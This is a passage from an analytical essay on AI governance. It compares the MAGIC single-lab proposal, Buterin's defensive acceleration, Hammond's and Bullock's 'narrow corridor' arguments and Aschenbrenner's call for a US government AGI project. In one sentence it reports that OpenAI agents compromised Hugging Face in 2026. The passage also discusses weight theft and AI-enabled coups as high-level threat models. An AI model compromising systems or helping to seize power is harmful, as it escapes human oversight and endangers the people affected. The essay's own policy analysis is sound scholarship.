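The case for a single laboratory relies heavily on the premise that the ability to train advanced models will spread. Hausenloy and colleagues expect more companies to gain this ability as investment grows and chips improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later and $10,000 after eight years.

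The same trend would make the ban harder to enforce. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as algorithms improve, but the limit is set in computation, not dollars, so cheaper chips would still let more people afford to exceed it. After eight years the consortium would be policing anyone with a few thousand dollars to spend, and training runs that were legal and harmless in the first year would be crimes. It would then need something closer to the surveillance Bostrom described than to a rule for cloud providers. The trend might slow down, and Hausenloy and colleagues claim only that limits on computing power will work in the short term. The consortium's best hope is probably to finish its safety research before the ban becomes unenforceable.

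The enforcement premise is persuasive for companies, which have commercial reasons not to hold back alone. Among states, it raises a problem that the MAGIC paper does not solve, because the consortium would have a monopoly on building AI but not on force. Its members would keep their armies, police and chip factories, and would inspect one another, so their agreement would be what Hobbes called a covenant without the sword. If a major power left, the others could refuse to sell it chips, but this would hurt a country that makes its own far less than one that imports them.

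Trade penalties are sometimes enough to make countries follow international rules. Ho and colleagues point out that states keep out flights from countries without certification from the UN's civil aviation body, and that many governments adopt the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, without being full members. But a country gains little by cheating on such rules, so arms control is again the closer comparison, and Ho and colleagues are less encouraging about it. Countries fear that others will cheat and that inspectors will learn their secrets. Negotiators struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention. But large AI projects need a lot of computing power, which makes them easier to find, and Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring might check a training run without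 exposing its contents.

Neither paper argues much for the transition premise. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States ban advanced training first. If China did not follow, American companies would lose their lead. If the United States used chip controls to make China follow, China might reasonably see the consortium as an American project to keep it weak, and would have a reason to build its own AGI before the controls took effect. Ho and colleagues' neutral coalition would reduce the fear of falling behind, but only once its technology was close to the best in the world, and the dangerous years come before then.

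MAGIC does better on competence than a pivotal act does, because its laboratory would have no competitor to beat and would have to stop when it could not show that a system was safe. If it could never show this, MAGIC would amount to a permanent ban plus a research institute, which is close to what MIRI later asked governments for. A single laboratory would reduce the variety of research, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. A network would also reduce the risk that everyone shares the same mistake, but each additional site would be another place where secrets could leak.

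The MAGIC paper calls for a sovereign but contains almost nothing about preventing abuse of its power. The paper discusses theft, leaks and profit-sharing at length, but it does not explain how members would vote, who would appoint the director or what would stop a few governments from using the laboratory's AI against the rest. A country could receive every medicine the consortium discovered and still have no say in what it built next. The security rules make this worse, because a government whose scientists cannot enter the laboratory has to rely on other people's accounts of what is inside. The problem may be solvable. In January 2026 the research group Forethought published a design for an international project that tries to limit its own power.

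### Buterin and defensive acceleration

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to a monopoly on AGI mainly because it would give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that the group would use it wisely. His essay "My techno-optimism" was a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted faster technological progress with few restraints (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and thinks that delaying technology in general by even a decade does enormous harm, but he also takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

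Buterin names MAGIC as an example. He argues that if the consortium did build superintelligence, it would naturally become a minimal world government, whatever the terms of its treaty. He had just seen a much smaller attempt at oversight fail. OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to be able to restrain the company, tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but would not give its reasons. Employees revolted and threatened to leave. Buterin thought the structure had given power to a handful of unaccountable people and had not worked.

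Buterin's deeper worry is how long bad rule could last. Even a despot has limited attention and must rely on officials and soldiers, who may refuse orders. Buterin credits such refusals with preventing nuclear wars and helping to open the Berlin Wall. He fears that AI surveillance and robot soldiers would permanently remove these limits, much like the AI police force that Bostrom imagined.

Buterin also ran nine polls across three platforms, asking whether respondents would prefer one group to have advanced AI a decade before everyone else or a ten-year delay for everyone. Depending on the poll, the group was a company, a government or a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small, and people who answer a cryptocurrency founder's questions online are probably more suspicious of central authority than most. The polls also didn't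 mention that delaying everyone for ten years requires somebody able to stop everyone, so respondents may have been choosing between two kinds of enforcer without noticing. Still, the result is a problem for MAGIC, whose supporters need public consent and would be asking for both the delay and the monopoly.

The alternative he proposed is "d/acc", in which the *d* stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and *acc* for acceleration. The idea is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves and to discourage those that favour attackers. If defence is easy, a society can tolerate a few malicious people without watching everyone, so it has less need of a Leviathan. Buterin's examples include:

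- Biology: cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people can make locally and take as a nasal spray within a month of a pandemic's start.
- Computer security: safer operating systems, and cryptography that lets someone prove that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen.
- Information: tools like Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when people who usually disagree both find them helpful.
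- Infrastructure: local supplies that would keep people alive if trade collapsed, since he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.

This is a good, direct objection to the offence premise because it treats the balance between attack and defence as something people can change, while the Hobbesian argument usually takes it as given. Unlike a world monopoly, masks and secure software are also useful even if the worst fears about AI turn out to be wrong.

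### Where defence is weak

Supporters of a single laboratory can answer that Buterin's programme covers the easier cases, and he largely agrees. He writes that the defensive technologies he describes do not yet deal with superintelligence. He also distrusts the other common alternative, many superintelligent AIs keeping one another in check. To stop any one program from dominating their network, Ethereum's developers cut the leading program's share from over 70% to under 45%, but this took constant deliberate effort. He expects AI to be less stable, since the strongest system might improve itself and pull ahead. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as a sudden leap that could let whoever found it first quickly make all the other improvements and take over everything. In that case a monopoly would come anyway, and supporters of MAGIC can fairly say that they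 would rather have the monopolist chosen by a treaty than by a race.

In the long term, Buterin proposes that people merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by running human minds on computers. The technology is unlikely to be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years.

Timing is a problem for ordinary defences too. Buterin observes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, as with smog and the ozone layer. Those problems developed slowly enough to leave decades for a response, but an engineered virus might not. Buterin himself notes that a person could order a genetic sequence and receive it within five days, and that nobody might ever learn who released the resulting virus. A vaccine one month after detection would save many lives, but it would not help people who caught a fast-spreading disease in the first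 weeks. Clean air would help them if somebody had already refitted the buildings.

Manipulation may be even harder to defend against. An attacker can train an AI to persuade by measuring whether people do what the attacker wants, but a defender has to teach an AI to tell manipulation from honest argument and has no measure of success that simple.

Ho and colleagues' doubt about the Collaborative also applies to d/acc. Some of the best defences against dangerous AI may be powerful AI systems that are dangerous if misused. If so, a decentralised world cannot simply publish them, and somebody has to decide who may use them.

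If defence is weak, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build AGI yet, not that one laboratory should. Buterin moved partly towards that view. Bitcoinist reported that he later proposed an emergency option to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. That would take a great deal of coercive power, but it would not give anyone sole possession of a superintelligence. Miotti also later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a worldwide halt.

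The best argument for keeping a laboratory is that a halt needs a way to end. If training keeps getting cheaper, the ban will become harder to enforce every year, and the world will eventually need either defences that work or an AI that is safe to build. MAGIC would assign that research to its own scientists. Someone who prefers Buterin's approach could assign it to many groups working on models below the limit, but their findings might not hold for models above it.

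## 2023 to 2025: AI and the choice between an overbearing state and a failing one

The economist Samuel Hammond considered what AI might do to governments if nobody carried out a plan such as a pivotal act or a single world laboratory. His three-essay series for the Foundation for American Innovation, *AI and Leviathan* (2023), takes its title from Hobbes. Hammond broadly shared Marc Andreessen's hopes for technology, but he had stopped being an anarchist after concluding that liberty depends on a capable state. He thought cheap AI would create strong pressure for an all-seeing government, and that if countries resisted the pressure, their governments might fall apart. He considered both outcomes dangerous and did not recommend a Leviathan.

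### X-ray glasses

Hammond asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothing. A wearer might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid early enough to save them, but nobody would have privacy. He thinks society could respond in three ways. People could change their customs and get used to nudity. They could protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the government could restrict the glasses and build an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everyone's eyewear and punish offenders.

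Hammond doesn't think a voluntary agreement to leave the glasses alone would last. Each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do, so everyone ends up with a pair, even if they would all have preferred a world without them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it supports the enforcement premise. He considers the glasses barely a metaphor, since AI can already locate people's bodies in a room from disturbances in the WiFi signal.

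The example probably makes enforcement look more intrusive than necessary. The glasses arrive overnight and are nearly undetectable, whereas the most advanced AI models come from a few companies with enormous data centres, which a government can inspect without searching anyone's home. The comparison fits better once a dangerous model is small enough to run on ordinary computers. Hammond wanted developers to keep releasing open-source models, which anyone can download, as a check on monopoly by the state or a handful of companies. But he warned that if dangerous abilities spread faster than defences, releasing everything could bring about the AI Leviathan that open-source enthusiasts fear. He said he was not arguing for a pause, and he mainly hoped to speed up defensive AI so that private protection became the easiest response. Buterin's proposal for defensive acceleration, published three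 months later, has much the same aim.

### How a few dangerous users set the rules

Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, because most people are not sociopaths, but he thinks the rare cases will still decide how everyone else has to live. He draws on the essayist Nassim Taleb's idea of "minority rule", which holds that a small group that cannot tolerate something often sets the rule for everybody. In an example Hammond takes from Taleb, many shared places ban peanuts even though fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy.

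Hammond draws his evidence from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and their aftermath. Nineteen terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, letters containing anthrax killed five more, and within a few months an airline passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe. The United States responded with airport searches, the Patriot Act and new surveillance systems. Hammond regards this as an overreaction, and notes that the fear of flying may have caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The fear of terrorism has since faded, but the security measures remain, and officials have used some of them against domestic threats.

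On this account, a state can grow more intrusive even if the offence premise is false, as long as voters believe it after a frightening attack. The state may also have reasons to encourage the belief. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) points out that a ruler who offers protection in exchange for obedience has less to offer when people stop feeling threatened.

The peanut example leaves out how much the rule inconveniences people. They accept a peanut ban because it barely affects them, and they would presumably object more to constant searches. But AI could make searches much less annoying. Hammond imagines an airport camera that checks travellers' faces against a database as they walk in, so that nobody has to take off their shoes. If surveillance is that convenient, parks and small businesses might adopt it too.

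Hammond concludes that AI puts liberal democracy "on a knife edge" between a "global singleton" that keeps order through Chinese-style mass surveillance and the collapse of the state. The airport example shows how surveillance could spread within a country, but not how it would produce a single world authority. To explain that, Hammond would need something like Bostrom's argument that a country endangers all the others if it refuses to watch its own citizens.

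### Did the printing press cause the English Civil War?

Hammond's main historical comparison is with the English Civil War, which Hobbes lived through. He argues that cheap printing helped religious dissenters find one another and made people more aware of how much they disagreed with their neighbours. When Parliament's control of the press "all but collapsed in 1643", radicals could organise against the Church more easily, while Parliament itself was challenging the Crown. The conflict ended in mass violence and the execution of the king. In the third essay, he starts by assuming that AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press.

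The dates give this limited support. As Hammond says, the press was about two centuries old by the 1640s, so its invention alone cannot explain a war in that decade. He argues that the war came just as printed output was taking off. But output may also have risen because people were quarrelling about religion and politics and wanted pamphlets about it. The fighting began in 1642, so a collapse of censorship in 1643 could not have started it. Historians usually date the collapse to 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced censorship. That date fits Hammond's argument better, but it also suggests that a political crisis freed the press, rather than that a freer press caused the crisis. The Dutch Republic was a major publishing centre with looser censorship than England, and it had no civil war in the 1640s.

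Hammond also claims that printing eventually led to strong, centralised states, which made individual rights enforceable. But his second essay provides a competing cause, military rivalry. European kingdoms raised armies, professionalised tax collection and threatened their neighbours, who had to do the same. This rivalry might have produced strong states with much less help from printing.

The best evidence in the series is a study of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. They found that the bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraph lines made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. Because the railways and telegraph reached different parts of the country at different times, the study is a much better test of cause and effect than a single war. However, it supports only half of Hammond's argument, that information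 technology can enlarge a government, and not the other half, that it can break one.

### Why governments might shrink

Hammond reads Hobbes in economic terms. He says the case for Leviathan rests on a negative externality, which is a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. As technology gives individuals more power, they have more ways to hurt one another, and the usual result is either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

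Whether a government has to address such harms depends on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because employing people is often cheaper than negotiating with contractors and monitoring them. Hammond applies the same reasoning to states. Everyone near a factory could in principle negotiate a payment for putting up with its smoke, but a pollution tax is far easier to arrange.

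AI could change the calculation by doing the bargaining and monitoring. Regulators might use it to write and enforce much more detailed rules, or private agreements might replace the regulators. Hammond expects liberal governments to become weaker relative to the rest of society, partly because companies adopt AI faster and partly because constitutions restrain companies less. He gives the example of a nearly perfect lie detector. The Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing an accused person to incriminate himself, but it doesn't bind most private organisations. American law forbids employers to force a lie detector test on their staff, but that ban would be almost impossible to enforce if the detector needed only a secret recording of someone's face.

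Hammond's third essay describes what he thinks will happen if the US government barely adapts. He draws on ride-hailing in New York, where taxis fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years as companies like Uber used ratings and tracking to do much of what the public taxi commission had done. He expects "AI-native" organisations, built from the start around teams of AI agents, to do the same to other public services. In his scenario, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts in the early 2030s, so private AI judges take over many disputes. Neighbourhoods later run their own drones and facial recognition. After 2040, the United States is a failed state except for an "archipelago" of small jurisdictions, some of them flourishing. Around 2045, engineers in a private city in California prepare to switch on a superintelligence, and no government is left that could stop them. Hammond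 argues that AI might weaken the institutions people need for the most dangerous stage before that stage arrives.

Ride-hailing is a rather mild example of a private company replacing the state, because Uber still relied on public roads, police and courts. A private judge needs someone to collect from a loser who refuses to pay. If each enclave has its own force to do this, the enclaves are small states, and Hammond argues in his second essay that a patchwork of small states would merge or be conquered. In his own scenario, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours. Collapse may therefore eventually lead to a Leviathan, as Hobbes would have expected.

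Some of Hammond's forecasts can already be checked. He expected AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers between 2024 and 2027, and the OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face in 2026 partly match this forecast. He did not expect federal regulation of frontier companies until about 2028 to 2031, but the US government was already intervening in the release of frontier models in 2026. At least in this area, officials reacted faster than his scenario of a slow and incompetent government would suggest.

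### The narrow corridor

Hammond's alternative to both outcomes comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They chart a country's history as a path, plotting the power of the state against the power of society. They call a state much stronger than society a despotic Leviathan, and one too weak to keep order or protect rights an absent Leviathan. Liberty survives in a corridor between the two, where a "shackled" Leviathan is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. The corridor widens as both become stronger.

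Hobbes would recognise the absent Leviathan as his state of nature, but he would not accept the shackled one. Acemoglu and Robinson expect state and society to keep struggling with each other, and think liberty depends on it. Hammond's examples are Switzerland, whose 26 cantons keep much of their power within a working federal state, and Afghanistan, where a weak state gave the Taliban an opportunity to supply order.

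In 2025 Hammond developed the idea with Justin Bullock, who studies public administration, and Seb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind. Their paper, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, gives several reasons why the corridor is narrow. Both state and society keep trying to gain power, the right balance differs between countries, and new technology can help one side more than the other. Industrialisation, for example, brought workers together in large numbers and made mass protest harder to suppress. Democracies adapted through measures such as social insurance and collective bargaining.

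### What AGI would do inside government

Bullock and colleagues examine three channels through which AGI could upset the balance: the decisions of individual officials, the structure of government agencies, and how citizens tell the government what they want. They define AGI as a system that performs as well as the top 10% of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

Many laws are tolerable because officials do not enforce them every time. Police rarely penalise a driver who rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction. Tesla's self-driving software learned this habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the US road safety regulator had the company recall it. If AI made every small offence visible, governments could punish them all, and these laws would become oppressive. But better automation could also be fairer. The US tax authority audits many low-income people who claim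 a particular tax credit because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to check. A more capable system could take their circumstances into account, and could also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

Replacing officials with AI also removes people who might refuse a despot's orders, the restraint Buterin valued. Bullock and colleagues doubt that AI agents would reliably have the same loyalties. They add that nobody can punish an AI as they would a person, and that a fault in one model could produce bad decisions in every agency that uses it. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues more hopefully that AI can often give officials more freedom to use their judgment while making them more accountable, for instance because the software records when they approve or override a decision. Those records would help citizens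 only if somebody outside the agency could see them and act on them.

Some decisions have already moved from local officials to central computer systems. With AGI, a whole agency could be a single system that copies itself as the work requires. Whoever controlled it would need the cooperation of very few people, and Bullock and colleagues think this centralisation may be the greatest danger in the machinery of government. The opposite danger is that organisations outside government use thousands of AI agents and become so effective that people stop relying on the state.

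Good software does not guarantee a stronger state, however. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

**Democratic input.** Citizens might each have a "digital twin", an AI that knows their views and can represent them on questions they have no time to study. Bullock and colleagues suggest that using a twin as a proxy would seem reasonable if it were right in 99% of cases. Elected representatives might then spend more time overseeing the AI than speaking for constituents. The twins could give governments far better information about what people want, but someone who controlled them could distort it, and citizens might lose a meaningful part in politics. Outsiders could also use AGI to manipulate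 opinion and undermine elections, which would weaken the state's legitimacy. Random errors by the twins would mostly cancel out across millions of voters, but if every twin ran on the same model and leaned the same way, even a 1% error rate could decide a close election.

These channels mostly concern what happens when governments adopt AGI, so they explain the despotic Leviathan better than the absent one, which depends mainly on how fast everyone else adopts it. A government could avoid the absent Leviathan by adopting AGI quickly and the despotic one by adopting it slowly, but the paper gives no way to work out the right speed.

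Bullock and colleagues recommend ways to make government more capable without making it less accountable. They propose AI whose reasoning people can inspect, agencies that combine AI with human judgment, clear authority for elected officials over automated ones, and privacy technology that lets someone prove a particular fact without handing over all their data. They also want governments to try new arrangements locally before adopting them widely. Most of this seems sensible, but some of it assumes that the balance between capability and accountability already exists. For example, they would allow the authorities to override privacy protections in defined circumstances, and a despotic government could define those circumstances as it liked. Human oversight has a similar weakness, because if the AI is faster and better at nearly everything, as they suppose, the person approving its recommendations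 may have little basis for rejecting one.

### Predictions or labels

The internet helped the Arab Spring bring down weak governments, while China's rulers studied the revolts and tightened their control. The corridor model can easily describe both results after the fact, but someone who knew only that the internet was coming could not have used it to predict which way each country would move.

Testing the model first requires measuring the two kinds of power. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four AI models score twelve countries from 0 to 10 on each, usually decade by decade. Most countries ended up roughly where the book puts them, but Zambia did not. Songhori had expected it to be a "paper" Leviathan, a state with formal institutions that it cannot enforce, but the models placed it inside the corridor. Songhori found this defensible given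 the country's peaceful transfers of power since 1991.

The agreement on the other countries is weak evidence because the book's answers were probably in the models' training data. The instructions described the task as placing countries on the book's chart, and one model's list of events in Britain from 1829 to 1838 included a note that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the period as movement within the corridor. Songhori also compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert judgments about political systems. For changes in state power, the correlation was only 0.04 for France and 0.07 for the United Kingdom. The correlations are low partly because the V-Dem measure covers control of territory, which barely changes in an established state, so the results depend heavily on how state power is defined. The corridor's edges on the charts are only illustrative, so no score would prove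 that a country had left it.

Hammond's claim about speed is more useful as a prediction. If companies and private groups adopt AI faster than a liberal government does, the government should lose functions to them. Researchers could check this by comparing adoption rates with, for example, the share of legal disputes that go to private arbitration. The corridor describes the result, but the forecast doesn't depend on it.

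The model is hard to apply in practice. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, an interview from around mid-2025, Hammond said that staying in the corridor would probably take something like DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk. He called its record a "huge mixed bag", crediting it with some overdue modernisation but also describing it as a means of restoring the president's control over the bureaucracy. On Acemoglu and Robinson's chart, strengthening the executive without strengthening the checks on it moves a country towards the despotic Leviathan. Hammond could reply that an ineffective bureaucracy leads to the absent Leviathan. Neither side can show that the other is wrong without a measure of where the country started.

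### Criticism and later views

The blog post *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* accepted the paper's framework and added that the outcome depends on who controls the technology. In the 2025 interview, however, co-host Daniel Barcay worried that Hammond's habit of calling technological change a "package deal" made people's choices seem less important than they are. Hammond answered that people can steer at certain moments without controlling the larger forces, just as a surfer needs both skill and a wave.

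The other host, Aza Raskin, objected that more powerful models were becoming harder to control. Hammond disagreed and said that even perfectly obedient AI would leave most of the problem unsolved, because a vengeful ex-boyfriend could order an agent to harass someone endlessly. This is a good argument that alignment is not enough, but it does not support his 2023 scenario's further assumption that alignment will be easy.

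By then Hammond thought "some kind of surveillance state" was probably inevitable and the remaining question was how to limit it. He also expected powerful AI to spread widely rather than produce a singleton, which makes one side of his original knife edge less likely, at least in its global form. Although he had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety in 2023, he said a secret government laboratory building advanced AI would be very dangerous. In 2026 he still described a knife edge, as Blaze Media reported, and wanted a state strong enough to enforce property, contracts and rights but bound by the rule of law. Dean Ball, another writer wary of state power, argued that year in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* that catastrophic risks "necessarily implicate Leviathan".

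In an interview with Forethought, Hammond also discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government in a very rich, automated society. A reader objected that the Emirates were probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war, and that the group's fighters had by some estimates killed about 60,000 people in the city of El Fasher. The corridor model compares a state's power with that of its own society, so it doesn't account for what a comfortable, orderly state does to people elsewhere.

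## 2024 to 2025: A national AGI project to keep the free world ahead

Hammond worried that governments would fail to keep up with AI, but Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to react late and then take charge of building it. He had been a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He was also starting an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in his forecasts.

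The series argues that AI will soon give whoever leads in it military dominance, and that private companies cannot protect it from spies. It concludes that the US government will have to run AI development with its allies, use part of its lead to make AI safe, and then offer other countries terms.

### From faster research to military dominance

Aschenbrenner forecasts AI progress in the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He compares GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high school student. He credits the progress to bigger computers, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing about threefold a year, which together makes roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years.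 His headline figure is 100,000-fold, which requires one of the two to grow faster than its trend. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

AI could then improve itself. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* describes hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, turning human-level AI into superintelligence. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that this timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner himself discusses the difficulty that developers were running out of internet text to train on. The comparison with schoolchildren is also an impression, and a trend in computing power does not show what the resulting models will be able to do.

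Aschenbrenner's chapter on military power, *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the 1991 Gulf War as its main example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had time to dig in. A US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's 20 to 30 years. He thinks the side with that lead could even disarm a nuclear power, using better sensors to find submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

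The Gulf War is weak evidence about nuclear powers. The coalition could miss some of Iraq's tanks and still win, but a country that attacked Russia or China would have to find nearly every missile, since one submarine can destroy several cities. The drones and interceptors would also take time to build, even if the designs arrived in weeks. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of only months might be enough, perhaps through hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces. This is the most speculative part of his case, but much of the rest of the argument only requires governments to believe in the advantage.

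He also relies on the premises about spread and offence. He says that weapons have consistently become cheaper for the damage they do, but offers no data series of the kind Hanson had asked for. He thinks a shortage of top scientists may be the main limit on North Korea's bioweapons programme, and that a stolen superintelligence would remove that limit. *V. Parting Thoughts* names his position "AGI Realism", whose first tenet is that superintelligence is a matter of national security.

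### Whether companies can keep the secret

A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Lock Down the Labs* argues that American companies cannot protect this file from a determined state. Aschenbrenner writes that Google DeepMind admitted it was at level 0 on its own security scale, where level 3 would keep out a country like North Korea and level 4 would have some chance of keeping out the most capable states. A spy might do almost as well by learning the key ideas behind a training method, which an engineer could explain in an hour. Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

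Competition makes it hard for labs to tighten security on their own. A lab that adopts strict security might work 10% more slowly and fall behind one that does not. But the country would be much better off keeping research that advances at 90% of full speed than giving all of it away. Labs face a small version of the problem Hobbes described, in which whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the others will follow.

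Aschenbrenner wants data centres cut off from outside networks, staff who work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. He reports a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a similar finding from the RAND Corporation that preventing theft by well-resourced states may be impossible without government help.

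The state could, however, vet employees, guard buildings and share intelligence while leaving companies in control of building the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes one attempt at a middle course, a non-profit project in which more than 50 participants from AI labs, national security and the data centre industry are writing a standard for defending against attacks by the most capable states.

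Governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and Klaus Fuchs passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that preventing the theft of AGI would require unprecedented security. This is a good reason for the state to be heavily involved, but a weaker one for a single project, which would put the most valuable secrets in one place.

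### The forecast and the recommendation

Aschenbrenner says in *IV. The Project* that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the mood in Washington to February 2020, when New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows a few weeks before the country shut down and Congress spent trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs to cause a similarly sudden change.

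He thinks the government might contract with the labs as it does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or the labs might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government. He does not expect soldiers to take over the labs. Congress would supply trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

He also thinks this ought to happen, preferably early, because officials who step in at the last minute will find that the secrets have already leaked. He admits he is not confident a government project would be competent, only that leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse.

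The forecast depends on how officials react to a threat, while the recommendation depends on whether a state project would be safer than the alternatives. Even a correct forecast would not support the recommendation, because a bad policy can be very hard to avoid. Aschenbrenner connects the two by arguing that if a project is coming anyway, people should work on making it a good one. That is reasonable advice if nobody can stop the project or replace it with something better.

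*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast by pointing to electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter replied that those industries had no choke point like an AGI's weights, and that the theft of those weights would be serious enough to force the government to get involved. The government probably would get involved, but its role could again be limited to security.

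### A president instead of a chief executive

Much of the case for the project concerns who would command superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a company that had it could plausibly stage a coup against the US government, and would not need the company's employees, because AI would already be doing most of their work. He does not trust the special boards that AI labs set up to restrain their leaders, since they "collapsed the first time they were tested". The US military, by contrast, has long been able to seize power and has not done so. He credits the Constitution, the courts and generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders, which have centuries of experience behind them. He adds that private companies are not given nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check.

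Aschenbrenner's argument is close to Hobbes's. In a footnote, he calls it an enormous achievement of civilisation that the government has the biggest guns, because this ended medieval "fights of all against all". Unlike Hobbes, he wants the sovereign to be bound by law. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, and that the government not hide the project from Congress and even the vice president, as it did with the Manhattan Project. Allied governments would provide a further check.

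In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) points out that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch, from anywhere on Earth. Polls find most Americans uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have proposed limits on first use, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to individuals, and she applies it to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to presidents. On that view, Aschenbrenner's project might only change which individual makes those decisions.

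Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that control of AI need not follow the rule for launching nuclear missiles. Presidents have sole authority to launch partly because an incoming attack might leave them only minutes to respond. A training run lasts months, so Congress could require several people to approve it. But Aschenbrenner expects an "insane year" in which the situation changes every week, and people would then be tempted to let one person decide.

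Aschenbrenner's account of dictatorship raises a more serious problem. Like Buterin, he fears that robot soldiers and police would free a dictator from the risk of revolt. But the same machines would obey an American president. If one of the main checks on a president is that generals refuse illegal orders, replacing soldiers with machines removes it, and centuries of experience with human armies are a poor guide to what would happen next. Judges and legislators would remain, but they would need somebody to carry out their decisions. The chief executive of an AI company would face even fewer checks, so Aschenbrenner has a good argument for public control. He has not shown, however, that the existing checks would survive the technology.

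### Spending the lead and offering terms

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the United States can slow down without falling behind. It might pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. A six-month pause would leave a country with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind, so that country would probably not pause.

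He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear an accident would also realise that falling a few months behind could mean permanent defeat. He contrasts this with arms control in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so either side would have gained very little by secretly building a few more. When arsenals are close to zero or technology is changing fast, a secret crash programme can overturn the balance. This argument supports the enforcement premise much better than the poor record of climate treaties, which he also mentions.

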